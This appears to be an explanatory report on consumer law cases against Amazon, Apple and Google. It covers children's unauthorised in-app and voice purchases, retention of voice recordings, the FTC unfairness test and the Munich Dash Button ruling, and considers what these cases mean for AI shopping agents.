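# Consumer protection cases against voice assistant makers and what they mean for AI agents

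## Voice assistants, AI agents and the consumer law that covers them

A voice assistant is software, such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri or Google Assistant, that records speech after a wake word and answers it or acts on it. Between 2014 and 2026, regulators and private plaintiffs brought cases against the companies behind these three products. They complained that children made purchases without a parent's permission, that the companies kept voice recordings too long, that devices recorded by accident, and that employees and contractors listened to recordings without users' knowledge. The main purchase cases concerned the companies' app stores, not orders placed by voice, so they apply only indirectly to voice assistants.

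The companies in these cases, and several newer ones, now offer AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks for a user, such as buying goods or changing accounts. Courts have ruled very little on such software, so predictions about how consumer law will treat it have to be based largely on the older cases.

### From wake word to stored recording

When someone says "Alexa, reorder dog food" to an Amazon Echo speaker, the microphones are already on. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), a study of accidental recording, explains that a smart speaker picks up the sound around it continuously because it has no push-to-talk button. A small neural network on the device compares that sound with a few permitted wake words, which takes about half of the speaker's processor time. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, the device stores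 and sends nothing until it finds a match or somebody presses a button.

Once the speaker finds a match for the wake word, its light turns blue and it starts sending audio to Amazon's servers. The audio includes a fraction of a second from before the wake word, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*. The servers then check for the wake word again with far more computing power, and if they do not find it, they stop processing and close the stream. A check of this kind in Google's Assistant drastically cut false alarms and missed only slightly more genuine wake words, according to *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (2021), a survey of the technique. The check does much less for privacy, because the words after the supposed wake word are sent along with it, and part of a private conversation has already left the house by the time the server detects the mistake. When recording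 starts without anyone saying the wake word, it is called an accidental activation, or a "false wake" by Amazon and a "false accept" in court papers. Amazon gives the name "Alex" as a typical cause.

If the second check succeeds, the servers turn the speech into text, so two records of the request now exist, an audio file and a transcript. Alexa works from the transcript and places the order with the account's default payment and shipping settings. Voice purchasing is on unless the account holder turns it off, and a spoken confirmation code is optional.

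The *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), filed against Amazon by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, alleged that Alexa's default settings kept recordings and transcripts of users' requests indefinitely, even for accounts that users had abandoned for years. The FTC also alleged that Amazon used these records to train and improve the product. Users can now have the records deleted after 3 or 18 months, or choose to save no recordings, in which case Amazon still keeps the transcripts for 30 days. Employees or contractors may hear or read a very small sample of requests to correct errors, such as Alexa mistaking a question about the weather in Austin for one about Boston. Even after a deletion, Amazon keeps a record of the actions Alexa took and may go on using systems it trained on the deleted data.

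Some Echo owners could once avoid most of these steps by having the device process commands locally. Amazon withdrew that setting on 28 March 2025 (Jackson, 2025, *Do You Hear What I Hear?*). *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will now be sent* (Reid, 2025) linked the change to Amazon's plan to give Alexa "agentic capabilities", which would turn the voice assistant into an agent.

### What an AI agent adds

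*Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), published by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, explains how AI agents differ from traditional automation and chatbots. It says an agent takes a goal in ordinary language, breaks it into subtasks, fetches data from other services and then acts, which may include making a payment. An agent may also store a memory of past dealings. Traditional automation follows rules written in advance, and a chatbot mostly produces answers and leaves the user to act on them. The DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators, likewise describes a shift from AI as a tool to AI that acts on a user's behalf.

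When an owner orders dog food through Alexa, the route from request to order is short, and Amazon controls the software, the shop and the card on file. If the owner instead tells an agent to keep the dog fed for under $50 a month, the agent has to work out the steps itself. It must choose a shop, decide whether another brand will do, compare a discounted subscription with a single bag, fill in a different company's checkout page and accept that company's terms. To pay, it needs a card number or the login to an account that holds one. Something can go wrong at any step, and the owner may see none of the steps before the charge arrives. The agent's maker, the shop and the payment company can each blame another for a mistake.

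How much an agent's owner sees depends on its design. Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, notes in a brief on agents' conflicts of interest that some agents pause for approval before each action and others run entire workflows unsupervised. It lists Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Perplexity, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that have built agents into browsers and apps since early 2025. In March 2026 the CMA found that consumers still mostly encountered agents with narrow powers, such as shopping agents that compare products and ask for confirmation before acting.

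Voice assistants and AI agents overlap. Alexa has long dealt with outside companies through "skills", which are voice apps from other developers. When a user doesn't name a skill, Amazon may send the request to several of them and launch the one it thinks fits best. The newer Alexa+ also turns on Follow Up Mode, which accepts further requests without a wake word. Amazon concedes that this feature can mistake a remark to someone else in the room for a request. An agent with a microphone can therefore have both the recording problems of voice assistants and the spending problems of agents.

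### Unfair and deceptive practices

Federal consumer protection in the United States rests mostly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Unfairness and deception have separate legal tests, so a practice can be one without being the other.

Congress wrote the test for unfairness into the statute in 1994, as subsection (n) of govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 45*, the official text. The FTC may call a practice unfair only if all three of these conditions hold:

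1. The practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

A furnace company met the test when its servicemen took customers' home furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the customers agreed to buy parts or services.

The FTC had explained each condition in a 1980 policy statement, which still guides how lawyers read the statute. Substantial injury usually means financial loss. A small loss counts if many people suffer it, but emotional distress ordinarily does not. The FTC expects shoppers to avoid injury themselves unless a seller's conduct interferes with their choices. It does not expect them to hire experts to test every product, which it considers too expensive to be practical. The third condition requires weighing the harms of a practice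 against its benefits, taking into account the burdens of a remedy, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate. The test does not consider motive, so a company can act unfairly without intending harm.

Privacy harms are an awkward fit for the first condition, substantial injury, because recording someone in their kitchen doesn't take money from them. The FTC still alleged substantial injury in the Alexa complaint, on the ground that Amazon used, without authorisation, information that people had asked it to delete. Amazon settled, so no judge had to decide whether this counted as substantial injury.

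Section 5 does not define deception. In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) drew a definition with three elements from decided cases. First, a statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. Second, the FTC judges it from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. Third, it must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. For example, a shop deceives consumers if it advertises a cheap television that it does not really intend to sell, to draw in customers for a more expensive one.

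A claim can be deceptive without having misled anyone, as long as it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The FTC's example, from a 1963 decision, is that a baker may sell "Danish pastry" made in America even if a few people think it comes from Denmark. Where a company aims a product at a particular group, such as children, the standard is a reasonable member of that group. Fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading headline. This matters especially for voice products, because a person talking to a loudspeaker has no page on which to read the fine print.

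### Children's data and wiretapping

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) governs data that companies collect online from children under 13. It applies to services aimed at children and to any operator that knows it is collecting a child's data. A recording of a child's voice counts as personal information. According to the FTC in 2023, an operator must tell parents that they can have the data deleted, give them the opportunity to delete it, and keep it no longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose of collection. The FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025. The rule is useful to the agency because a company that knowingly breaks an FTC rule can owe civil penalties for a first offence, which are usually unavailable when a company breaches only the general words of Section 5.

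Private plaintiffs brought wiretap law into the voice assistant cases. The federal Wiretap Act prohibits using a device to intentionally intercept conversations, though it generally permits recording if one party consents. California's Invasion of Privacy Act is stricter and requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation. Both statutes let individuals sue for fixed sums without proving financial loss, which is a considerable help to people whose only complaint is that a smart speaker recorded them. The difficulty is proving intent, because a company can argue that it did not intend accidental activations.

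### What counts as precedent

Strictly, a precedent is a court's decision on a point of law that later courts must or may follow. People also use the word loosely for any earlier outcome they expect to see again. Most of the voice assistant cases are precedents only in this looser sense.

A court ruling on liability carries the most weight. The clearest one here is from 2016, when, according to the FTC, a federal district court held that Amazon had unfairly billed account holders for children's in-app purchases. A district court's reasoning binds only the parties. Other judges may choose whether to adopt it, and only a court of appeals can bind the district courts beneath it. Amazon's suit against Perplexity, which makes a browser with a shopping agent, produced a preliminary injunction. That is a weaker kind of ruling because it rests on a judge's prediction of who will probably win.

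Consent orders make up the largest group. In a consent order, a company settles with a regulator and accepts binding terms without a court deciding whether it broke the law. The FTC's 2014 cases against Apple and Google over app store purchases ended this way, as did its later cases over Alexa, Ring cameras and the game company Epic Games. The FTC described the Alexa case as a $25 million settlement, and the Justice Department called the violations alleged when it announced the outcome. The Amazon Prime case ended in a settlement too, but only after the judge had decided part of it. The FTC brought that case partly under ROSCA, a statute on recurring online charges.

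A consent order shows what conduct a regulator objects to and what terms it will accept, but it binds only the parties to it. Under subsection (m) of the govinfo text of the statute, if the FTC wins a contested proceeding before the agency and issues a final order, it can seek penalties from other companies that knowingly do the same thing, even if they took no part in the proceeding. The provision excludes consent orders, and it does not cover the 2016 ruling because that came from a court. An agent developer is therefore not liable for departing from the Alexa order, although it must obey the statutes behind it.

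Class settlements establish even less. Apple and Google settled private suits over accidental recordings by Siri and Google Assistant without admitting wrongdoing, and a judge reviewing such a settlement decides whether it is fair to the class members, not whether the company broke the law. Earlier rulings in the same suits can be more instructive, because a judge who refuses to dismiss a claim has found that the law would support it if the plaintiffs' allegations were true. In a similar suit over Alexa, a federal judge allowed users to proceed as a class in 2025, but that ruling did not find that Amazon broke the law either.

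The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they answer for an AI agent as they do for an employee, even if another company supplied it. The law firm RPC points out in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* that the guidance has no legal force of its own, though it indicates what the regulator will expect when it enforces the underlying law. That law allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The guidance concerns agents that businesses use to deal with customers, not personal agents that customers send out to shop. The CMA describes a joint statement by the UK regulators, dated 30 October 2026, as covering how existing law applies to personal agents.

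FTC guidance can become law. In 1980, the FTC explained what it considered unfair in a letter to two senators, and in 1994 Congress enacted the letter's central test. Congress has never enacted the test in the FTC's 1983 letter on deception, though courts routinely rely on that letter.

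## Children's purchases in app stores: the FTC against Apple, Google and Amazon

In 2014 the FTC took action against Apple, Google and Amazon over money that children had spent inside games on phones and tablets. The children often didn't know that tapping a button cost real money, and their parents found the charges later. Apple and Google settled. Amazon fought its case and lost in 2016, so its case was the only one of the three to produce a court ruling on the question.

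### How a free game produced a bill

Dragon Story, a game that Apple's App Store described as free and rated suitable for four-year-olds, let children hatch and raise virtual dragons. When a dragon was hungry, the game linked to a screen titled "Stock Up!", which sold gold, coins and food side by side. Players got coins and food with the game's own currency, but gold cost real money, up to $99.99 for the largest amount. One reviewer complained of $534 in charges over two days. These details come from the FTC's published record of the case, *In the Matter of Apple Inc* (2014), which also mentions a parent whose daughter ran up $2,600 in a game called Tap Pet Hotel.

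Apple required customers to link their device to an iTunes account before they could install any app, even a free one. The account drew on a credit card, a PayPal account or a prepaid balance. Apple billed in-app purchases to that account and kept 30% of the money. A child therefore never had to enter a card number, and the only real obstacle to buying something was the account password.

At first, when a parent typed the password to install a game, Apple did not ask for it again for 15 minutes. If the parent installed a free game and handed over the iPad, the child could buy things during that time by pressing "Buy". In March 2011 Apple began to ask for the password at the first purchase inside a game, but this also opened a 15-minute window. The prompt mentioned neither the charge nor the window, so a parent who typed the password for a 99-cent item unknowingly approved any number of further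 purchases during those 15 minutes, at up to $99.99 each.

Apple made two more changes in 2013. In the spring it added the words "Offers In-App Purchases" in small print to each app's information page, without explaining what they meant. In September it reversed the order of the two pop-ups, so the price appeared after the password prompt instead of before it. It still did not tell parents that entering the password allowed further purchases without it for 15 minutes.

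According to the FTC, Google did not even require a password when it introduced these charges in 2011, and children could incur them by clicking through pop-up boxes. Google added a password prompt in mid- to late 2012, but the prompt again gave no information about the charge, and each entry allowed further charges without a password for 30 minutes. Single charges could reach $200. Google employees called such charges "friendly fraud" and "family fraud", and described them as a leading source of refund requests. Google's practice was to send parents seeking refunds to the app's developer first.

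The FTC charged both companies with unfairness, not deception. It argued that billing people for purchases they had not authorised was unfair in itself. It had made the same argument against fraudsters for years.

### What Apple and Google agreed to

Both settlements require "express, informed consent", which the FTC defined in nearly the same words for each company. The account holder must do something that clearly authorises the charge, such as entering a password, close in time to both the purchase and a clear disclosure of its terms. The company must also design the request so that the person answering it is likely to be the account holder and not the child. A "Buy" button alone would not meet this requirement, because a child can press it.

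A company may ask for consent to a single purchase or to future purchases, and the required disclosures differ. For a single purchase, it must tell the account holder what the charge is for, the exact amount, and which account will be charged. For future purchases, it must explain how long the permission lasts, which apps it covers, which account will be charged, and how to change or withdraw the permission. It must also provide an immediate way to reach those settings. Google must specify the devices covered as well. The account holder can withdraw the permission at any time.

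The FTC also defined what counts as a clear disclosure. An ordinary consumer must be able to notice and understand written text, and the company may not mix it with unrelated information, which rules out hiding it in the terms and conditions. A spoken disclosure must have a volume and cadence that an ordinary consumer can follow. The rule on spoken disclosures is the part that would fit a voice assistant, though it had little to do with children's games.

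These terms left the companies a good deal of freedom. Apple did not have to ask for a password at every purchase. It could keep its 15-minute window if it told parents about it, and it had to obtain consent to future charges only once per device. Neither company had to set a spending limit, so a parent who knowingly opened a window could still face a large bill. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* (2014) with Google also exempts from the consent requirement any charge that a user incurs on a screen Google does not control.

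The refund terms favoured parents. Account holders only had to state that a minor had made the purchase and that it was accidental or unauthorised. Apple and Google could refuse only with credible evidence that the request was fraudulent. Apple had 14 days to pay, and Google had 10, or 30 if it paid by cheque, though a fraud investigation could extend these deadlines. Both had to email everyone who had made an in-app purchase. eWeek's *Google Begins In-App Purchase Refund Process Under FTC Settlement* reported that Google's refunds covered purchases from 1 March 2011 to 18 November 2014.

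Apple had to refund at least $32.5 million within a year and Google at least $19 million, and each had to pay any shortfall to the FTC. Apple could have met its minimum with $65 million in refunds for in-app purchases of any kind, because it was allowed to assume that half of those refunds concerned children.

Both orders last for 20 years, and neither company admitted the allegations. In 2014 a company that broke such an order could owe up to $16,000 per violation.

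### The dissent in the Apple case

The FTC's commissioners approved the Apple settlement by three votes to one, as Inside Privacy reported. The vote against came from Joshua Wright, an economist. Wright accepted that some parents had lost money, but argued that the FTC had not shown that the harm was substantial or that it outweighed the benefits of Apple's design. (Wright took no part in the Google vote.)

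Wright began with the size of the harm. Apple had passed 50 billion app downloads by May 2013, so even 200,000 complaints would be only four per million downloads. Wright then assumed that unauthorised purchases totalled $325 million, ten times the minimum refund. That was about 4.6% of App Store sales since the store opened, but only 0.08% of Apple's sales of phones, tablets and music players.

Ramirez and Brill (2014), in *Statement of Chairwoman Edith Ramirez and Commissioner Julie Brill*, replied for the majority that a company with a huge customer base may not injure large numbers of people just because they are a small percentage of its customers. They also thought Wright had chosen the wrong comparison. The case concerned parents whose children played games with purchases in them, and the total number of downloads does not show how many of those parents lost money. The majority's argument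 is stronger on this point, because under the statute, whether an injury is substantial is a separate question from whether benefits outweigh it.

Wright also thought that most parents could have avoided the charges, because the password prompt should have alerted them that they were authorising something. Apple also emailed receipts, explained the window in its terms and conditions, and offered parental controls that could switch off in-app purchases or require a password each time. Until March 2011, entering the password to install a game also opened the window, and Wright conceded that parents may have had no reasonable way to avoid the charges in that period. Ramirez and Brill answered that parents could not guard against a window nobody had told them about, and that a notice in the terms and conditions was not enough. A receipt might alert a parent to the problem, but only after the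 first charges.

The hardest part of the dissent to answer is the weighing of costs and benefits. More explanation helps parents who would otherwise get a surprise bill, but it slows down everyone else. Wright estimated how much delay would cancel out the gain. Let *p* be the share of customers who make unauthorised purchases, *c* the cost to each of getting a refund, and *y* the cost of the extra explanation to each of the others. The costs and benefits balance when

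*p* × *c* = (1 − *p*) × *y*

Wright set *p* at 0.08%, the figure from the comparison with device sales, and *c* at $11.95, the average pay for half an hour's work. This makes *y* slightly less than one cent, so the explanation would do more harm than good if it caused other customers more than about a penny's worth of lost time or annoyance per transaction.

The result depends heavily on *p*. With Wright's own figure for App Store sales, 4.6%, the threshold rises to about 58 cents. The calculation also assumes that every parent notices the charge, gets the money back and loses only half an hour. And it counts the cost of the explanation at every transaction, although Apple could meet the order by obtaining consent once per device.

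Wright made a stronger point when he complained that the FTC had no evidence of its own. Its staff had not surveyed customers or tested how they reacted to different prompts. Ramirez and Brill thought such a study unnecessary because Apple could solve the problem with "a few words on an existing prompt", with almost no burden on anyone. That is plausible, but they did not test this claim either.

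Maureen Ohlhausen, a commissioner who voted for the settlement, objected to Wright's method. She argued that the FTC was challenging one practice, the failure to explain the window, and should weigh the harm from that practice against its benefits. Wright had instead counted the value of the whole Apple platform, which she said customers would not lose if Apple added a sentence to the prompt. Wright replied that how much a device explains, and when, is part of what people pay for in an Apple product, so changing the prompts could affect all of Apple's customers. In *Weigh the Label, Not the Tractor*, Ohlhausen (2015) later called the commissioners' statements their most comprehensive discussion of unfairness since a 1984 case.

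Wright also argued that nobody can foresee every fault in complex software, so it is efficient to release it and correct faults as they appear, as Apple had done in March 2011. Ohlhausen agreed with the principle but pointed out that Apple had received more than 10,000 complaints by then and still had not explained the window. Wright expected Apple to disclose enough out of self-interest, because unhappy customers are bad for sales. Ramirez and Brill doubted this, since customers on two-year phone contracts could not easily leave.

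### Amazon's changes between 2011 and 2014

Amazon's Appstore sold apps for Kindle Fire tablets and Android devices. Amazon introduced in-app charges in November 2011 and changed the rules several times before the FTC sued in July 2014. The table draws on two law firms' accounts of the ruling, one by Proskauer and the other Kelley Drye's *Federal Court Finds Amazon Liable for Kids' In-App Purchases*.

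| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2011 | Amazon introduces in-app charges and asks for no password. |
| March 2012 | Amazon requires a password for a charge over $20. |
| August 2012 | The FTC notifies Amazon that it is investigating. |
| February 2013 | Amazon also requires a password for a second purchase within five minutes of the first, and whenever parental controls are on. |
| Later in 2013 | Amazon mentions "In-App Purchasing" on apps' description pages and requires a password for first-time purchases. |
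| June 2014 | On newer devices, Amazon asks account holders before their first purchase whether to require a password for later ones. |

The $20 threshold did little to protect parents whose children bought many small things. A child could buy five items at $19.99 each, $99.95 in total, without entering a password. The February 2013 rules closed part of this gap, but a child could still avoid them by waiting six minutes between purchases. Once somebody entered a password, Amazon often allowed further purchases for the next hour, four times as long as Apple's window. Courthouse News' *Amazon Must Pay for Billing Children* gives the 2012 threshold as $20 or more, a difference of a cent.

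### Whether a child can act for a parent

Amazon first asked the court to dismiss the case. Judge John Coughenour of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington refused in December 2014 (*Order Denying Defendant Amazon's Motion to Dismiss*, 2014).

Amazon objected that the FTC had invented "express informed consent" as a new legal standard. The words do not appear in the relevant part of the FTC Act. Coughenour found no meaningful legal difference between billing people without express informed consent and billing them without authorisation, which courts had long treated as an injury. The legal test remained the statute's three conditions for unfairness, and a lack of consent was evidence that Amazon had met them. Apple and Google have to follow the detailed definition because they agreed to it in their settlements.

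Amazon's more inventive argument relied on the law of agency, which governs when one person (the agent) can make commitments for another (the principal). An agent has actual authority when the principal has agreed to let the agent act, and apparent authority when the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. Amazon argued that a parent who hands over a tablet gives the child one of these kinds of authority, so the purchases were authorised.

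Coughenour accepted that these principles could play a part in FTC Act cases, but noted that courts generally use them to decide whether a company is responsible for its own agents. Courts have rarely found that someone had apparent authority to spend a consumer's money. In *FTC v. Verity* (2006), a federal appeals court held that people had not authorised charges to their phone lines merely by connecting the lines to their computers. The one contrary case the *Verity* judges identified came from aviation, and it depended on that industry's customs as well as on the fact that the customer had handed over a means of payment.

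Coughenour did not settle the question, because the answer depended largely on Amazon's terms and conditions, which the court could not consider at that stage. But the judge was "not inclined" to extend apparent authority to children without better legal support, and added that Amazon might be liable even with proof of authorisation. An unfair billing case will usually involve deception or a lack of authorisation, but the statute does not strictly require either.

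### The 2016 ruling

On 26 April 2016 Coughenour granted the FTC summary judgment on liability, meaning the undisputed facts were enough to decide the question without a trial. Amazon had asked for a more demanding definition of unfairness, but the judge refused and applied the statute's three conditions as written. An FTC account quotes the main passages of the ruling.

On the first condition, substantial injury, Coughenour followed *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind judges in Seattle. Under that decision, the FTC does not have to prove deceit, only that consumers were injured by something "for which they did not bargain".

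Amazon answered that customers who complained had lost nothing because it refunded them. Coughenour thought this confused the number of complaints with the amount of harm. Given the store's design, many customers had probably never noticed that they had made a purchase, so they would not have asked for a refund. He counted the time that others spent seeking refunds as a further injury. Amazon's stated policy also ruled out refunds for in-app purchases, so customers who read it had little reason to ask. This reasoning contradicts one of the assumptions behind Wright's penny, since a parent who never notices a $20 charge loses $20 rather than half an hour.

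On the second condition, Amazon argued that a reasonable customer would have spotted the risk and avoided it. Coughenour found that most consumers did not know in-app purchases existed when Amazon introduced them, and that nobody should expect charges in an app labelled "FREE". Amazon pointed to the notice on its description pages, but the judge noted that the words "In-App Purchasing" were smaller than the rest of the text. The words linked to an explanation, yet Amazon had not underlined them and had used the same font and colour as the rest of the text, so a customer had no reason to click.

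Amazon said customers prefer a quick, seamless experience, in effect counting the missing password as a benefit. Judge Coughenour was willing to assume that they do. But a company can ask for consent and still offer a smooth purchase, and a clear request at the start might be smoother than Amazon's changing and "somewhat unpredictable" password prompts. Like Ohlhausen in her answer to Wright, Coughenour considered the benefit of not asking for consent, and he saw almost none.

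### No injunction, and refunds on request

The FTC also wanted a permanent injunction, a court order forbidding Amazon to bill account holders without their consent. Amazon argued that it had fixed the problem before the FTC sued, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Amazon Fights Injunction in FTC Action Over In-App Billing Practices*. Stopping a violation does not by itself protect a company from an injunction, because the company could start again once the case is over. But the FTC has to show a "cognizable danger" that the violation will recur, which is more than a mere possibility.

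Coughenour decided that the FTC had not shown this. Since June 2014, Amazon had clearly told customers about in-app charges and what they were agreeing to. But according to Davis+Gilbert, another law firm, owners of first-generation Kindle devices could still make purchases of $1 or less without a password. Amazon had not sold those devices since 2012, and the judge treated the remaining risk to their owners as a reason for compensation, not for an order about the future.

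Apple and Google admitted nothing but accepted 20 years of supervision and the risk of penalties for each violation. Oddly, Amazon received no order about its future conduct, even though a court had found it liable. It had changed its system one month before the FTC sued and almost two years after learning of the investigation. A company in the same position could reasonably conclude that it is worth fixing a fault late if it does so before being sued.

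The FTC asked for a lump sum of $26.5 million from Amazon, but Coughenour rejected it as too high in November 2016, according to Fortune's *Judge Reaches Verdict on Amazon Purchases Made By Kids Without Parents' Permission* (2016). The judge also rejected refunds as gift cards, and instead ordered Amazon to notify affected customers and repay those who claimed within a year. Estimates of the total varied widely, and a Reuters report in Entrepreneur mentioned $86 million in unauthorised charges, more than three times what the FTC had requested. Repaying individual claims avoided the need to choose a figure. In 2021 the Supreme Court limited the FTC's power to obtain refunds in this way.

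Both sides appealed in January 2017, the FTC over the refused injunction and Amazon over liability. Amazon asked to postpone the refunds during the appeals, relying partly on Wright's dissent in the Apple case to argue that the law was unsettled. Coughenour still disagreed with Amazon's arguments but saw "a small amount of room for debate". The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting Amazon's Motion to Stay Monetary Relief* postponed the refunds, mainly because Amazon could not have recovered the money from customers if it had won on appeal.

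The appeals court never ruled because both sides had withdrawn their appeals by April 2017. Davis+Gilbert (2017) reported that month that the liability decision could no longer change. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Minute Order* gave Amazon until 1 June 2017 to open the claims process. The FTC estimated that about $70 million in charges might qualify for refunds.

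That figure was the most Amazon might have to repay. Unlike Apple and Google, Amazon had no minimum to meet, so it kept whatever customers did not claim. That was a weakness, given the finding that many of them had never noticed the charges. Amazon had to contact customers, and its claims page would list each customer's potentially eligible purchases, but parents still had to open the message, recognise which purchases their children had made up to five and a half years earlier, and ask for the money.

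## Orders placed by voice or by one button

An order placed through an Echo speaker normally needs no password, and it is often for a physical product rather than an item in a game.

### How Alexa takes an order

In early 2017, a customer placed a voice order by asking Alexa for a product and then answering "yes" when Alexa asked for confirmation, Amazon told the fact-checking site Snopes. Customers could return physical goods for free. Voice purchasing was on by default, and Alexa did not distinguish one person's voice from another's, according to Fortune (2017). In the Alexa app, account holders could turn voice purchasing off or set a four-digit code that Alexa would ask for with each order.

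The exchange takes longer when the customer hasn't settled on a product. According to Android Police, Alexa reads out the names, overall ratings and top reviews of recommended products, and the customer says "next" to hear about another or "buy now" to start the checkout. If there is a code, the customer says it at the end. Anyone in the room can hear a spoken code, which is a weakness in a home with children.

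Amazon has since added a check on who is speaking. Amazon's *Turn Alexa Voice Purchasing On or Off* explains how account holders can disable voice purchasing by selecting "No one", or limit it to family members whose voices Alexa recognises. Account holders can also have Alexa ask for the four-digit code only when it does not recognise the speaker, according to Android Central's *How to prevent kids from making purchases on your Amazon Echo devices*.

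According to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*, the voice check does not cover payments through Amazon Pay or digital purchases, including Kindle books, audiobooks, videos and Alexa skills. Parents can switch off children's purchases of skills or require approval for them, but only if they know about that separate setting.

Amazon doesn't distinguish between the original Alexa and Alexa+ in its instructions. A writer for Tom's Guide, whose children bought something called "Extreme Fart Extension" through Alexa in a home with Alexa+, recommends the same two controls. The writer advises parents of young children to turn voice purchasing off completely, and anyone who wants to keep it to set the code.

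### The dollhouse and the cat food

Voice purchasing became a public issue in January 2017, when a six-year-old in Texas asked her family's Echo, "Can you play dollhouse with me and get me a dollhouse?" A $160 KidKraft Sparkle Mansion and four pounds of sugar cookies arrived. On 5 January, a presenter covering the story for a San Diego television station repeated the girl's request on air, including the word "Alexa". Viewers complained that their Echoes had then tried to order dollhouses, according to The Register's *TV anchor says live on-air 'Alexa, order me a dollhouse'* (2017).

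Many retellings said that the viewers' devices had bought dollhouses. Snopes looked for a viewer this had happened to and could not find one. Its staff also said the girl's words to two Alexa devices, and neither offered to sell them a dollhouse. Only the word "order" seemed to start a purchase, and Alexa then asked for a "yes" to each item. These tests came a month after the story broke, though, so Amazon could have changed Alexa's responses by then. It is also a little unclear how the girl's own order was placed, because her mother showed a log of the request in which Alexa answered that it couldn't find the answer to the question.

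If the confirmation step worked as Amazon described, it protected the viewers much better than it protected the girl's parents. Confirmation catches orders that nobody meant to place, such as one triggered by a newsreader on television, who won't answer "yes" when the speaker asks. But a child who asks for a dollhouse usually means it and can confirm the order, and in 2017 the speaker accepted a child's "yes" just as it would an adult's.

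A British complaint tested the same safeguard a few months later. In a television advertisement for the Echo Dot, a man's voice said, "Alexa, re-order Purina cat food". A viewer complained that it had made their own Echo Dot place an order, and that the advertisement was socially irresponsible. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which regulates UK advertising, rejected the complaint in February 2018. It was the regulator's first ruling on a television advertisement that accidentally activated a voice assistant, according to The Drum's *Amazon TV ad dodges ASA ban* (2018).

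Amazon told the ASA that it marked its advertisements so that customers' devices would ignore them. The marking evidently failed in this case, because the viewer's account showed an order for cat food. Amazon said it would have automatically cancelled and refunded the order unless the viewer confirmed it, but the viewer cancelled it first.

The ASA accepted this account and concluded that nobody could make a purchase "without the account owner's knowledge". The facts Amazon gave it don't fully support this conclusion, because Amazon's process ensured that somebody confirmed the order but not that the account owner did. The ASA also applied only the advertising code's rule on social responsibility, so it did not rule on whether spoken orders comply with consumer law.

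### Why children's voice orders make a weaker case

A regulator could bring a case over children's voice orders like the one the FTC won against Amazon in 2016, but substantial injury would be harder to prove. Parents who would overlook a charge from a game are likely to notice when a product such as a dollhouse is delivered, and they can return it for free.

Few people have shopped by voice. Lell and Kettner (2021), in *Kurzgutachten zu Amazon Alexa*, a report for Germany's federation of consumer organisations, called voice shopping a niche. Estimates of the share of German consumers who used it ran from 2% to 11%. Among people who owned a voice assistant, 19% in Germany and 25% in the United States bought things with it, while most German users used theirs to play music. Voice shopping may be growing, though it could still be small. Amazon said in early 2026 that customers completed three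 times as many purchases with Alexa+ as with the original Alexa, according to Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026).

Refunds would not necessarily protect Amazon, since Judge Coughenour counted the time spent seeking them as an injury, and repacking a dollhouse to return it takes time. The default setting would also count against the company, since parents cannot be expected to turn off a feature they do not know is on.

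Digital purchases would be the best target for such a case. Amazon's 2017 promise of free returns covered physical products, and its voice check excludes digital ones. When a child buys an add-on for an Alexa skill, no parcel arrives and a parent may overlook the charge, much as happened in the app stores.

### The Dash Button in Munich

European consumer groups instead challenged Amazon's ordering methods on the ground that Amazon told customers too little before they ordered. The groups did not need to show that the wrong person had placed an order.

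Amazon's Dash Button was a small plastic device that a customer could stick next to the dishwasher and press when the detergent ran low. It cost €4.99, which Amazon credited against purchases. According to OLG München (2019), the judgment of Munich's appeal court, the customer first used Amazon's app to connect the button to the home Wi-Fi and choose a product, and the app showed the price and quantity at that point. After that, each press sent an order, even if the customer's phone was off.

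Article 8(2) of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 covers online orders that oblige a consumer to pay. It has two parts:

1. Directly before the order, the trader must clearly tell the consumer the main characteristics of the product and the total price. For a subscription or other continuing contract, the trader must also state how long it lasts.
2. When placing the order, the consumer must explicitly acknowledge that it means paying. If the consumer orders with a button or a similar function, its label must say "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear.

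If the trader does not comply with the second part, the order does not bind the consumer. Each EU country writes the directive into its own law, and Germany did so in section 312j of its Civil Code.

The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia sued Amazon over its Dash Button and won in a Munich regional court in March 2018 (Verbraucherzentrale NRW, *Amazons Dash Button bricht Gesetze auf Knopfdruck*, 2018). The appeal court upheld that judgment on 10 January 2019 and found that Amazon had broken both parts of the rule, according to the headnotes in OLG München's *Unzulässigkeit des Angebots eines "Dash Buttons" für Bestellungen bei Amazon* (2019). The button carried a brand logo but no words about payment, and Amazon did not give the product details and total price immediately before each order.

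Amazon could have fixed the first breach with a printed label. The second was much harder to fix on a device without a screen, because the price could change between presses. Amazon showed the price in the app during set-up and sent a notification after each order. The lawyers Stadler and Königseder explain that the regional court had rejected both as substitutes, because information shown at set-up did not count for later orders and a notification after the order came too late.

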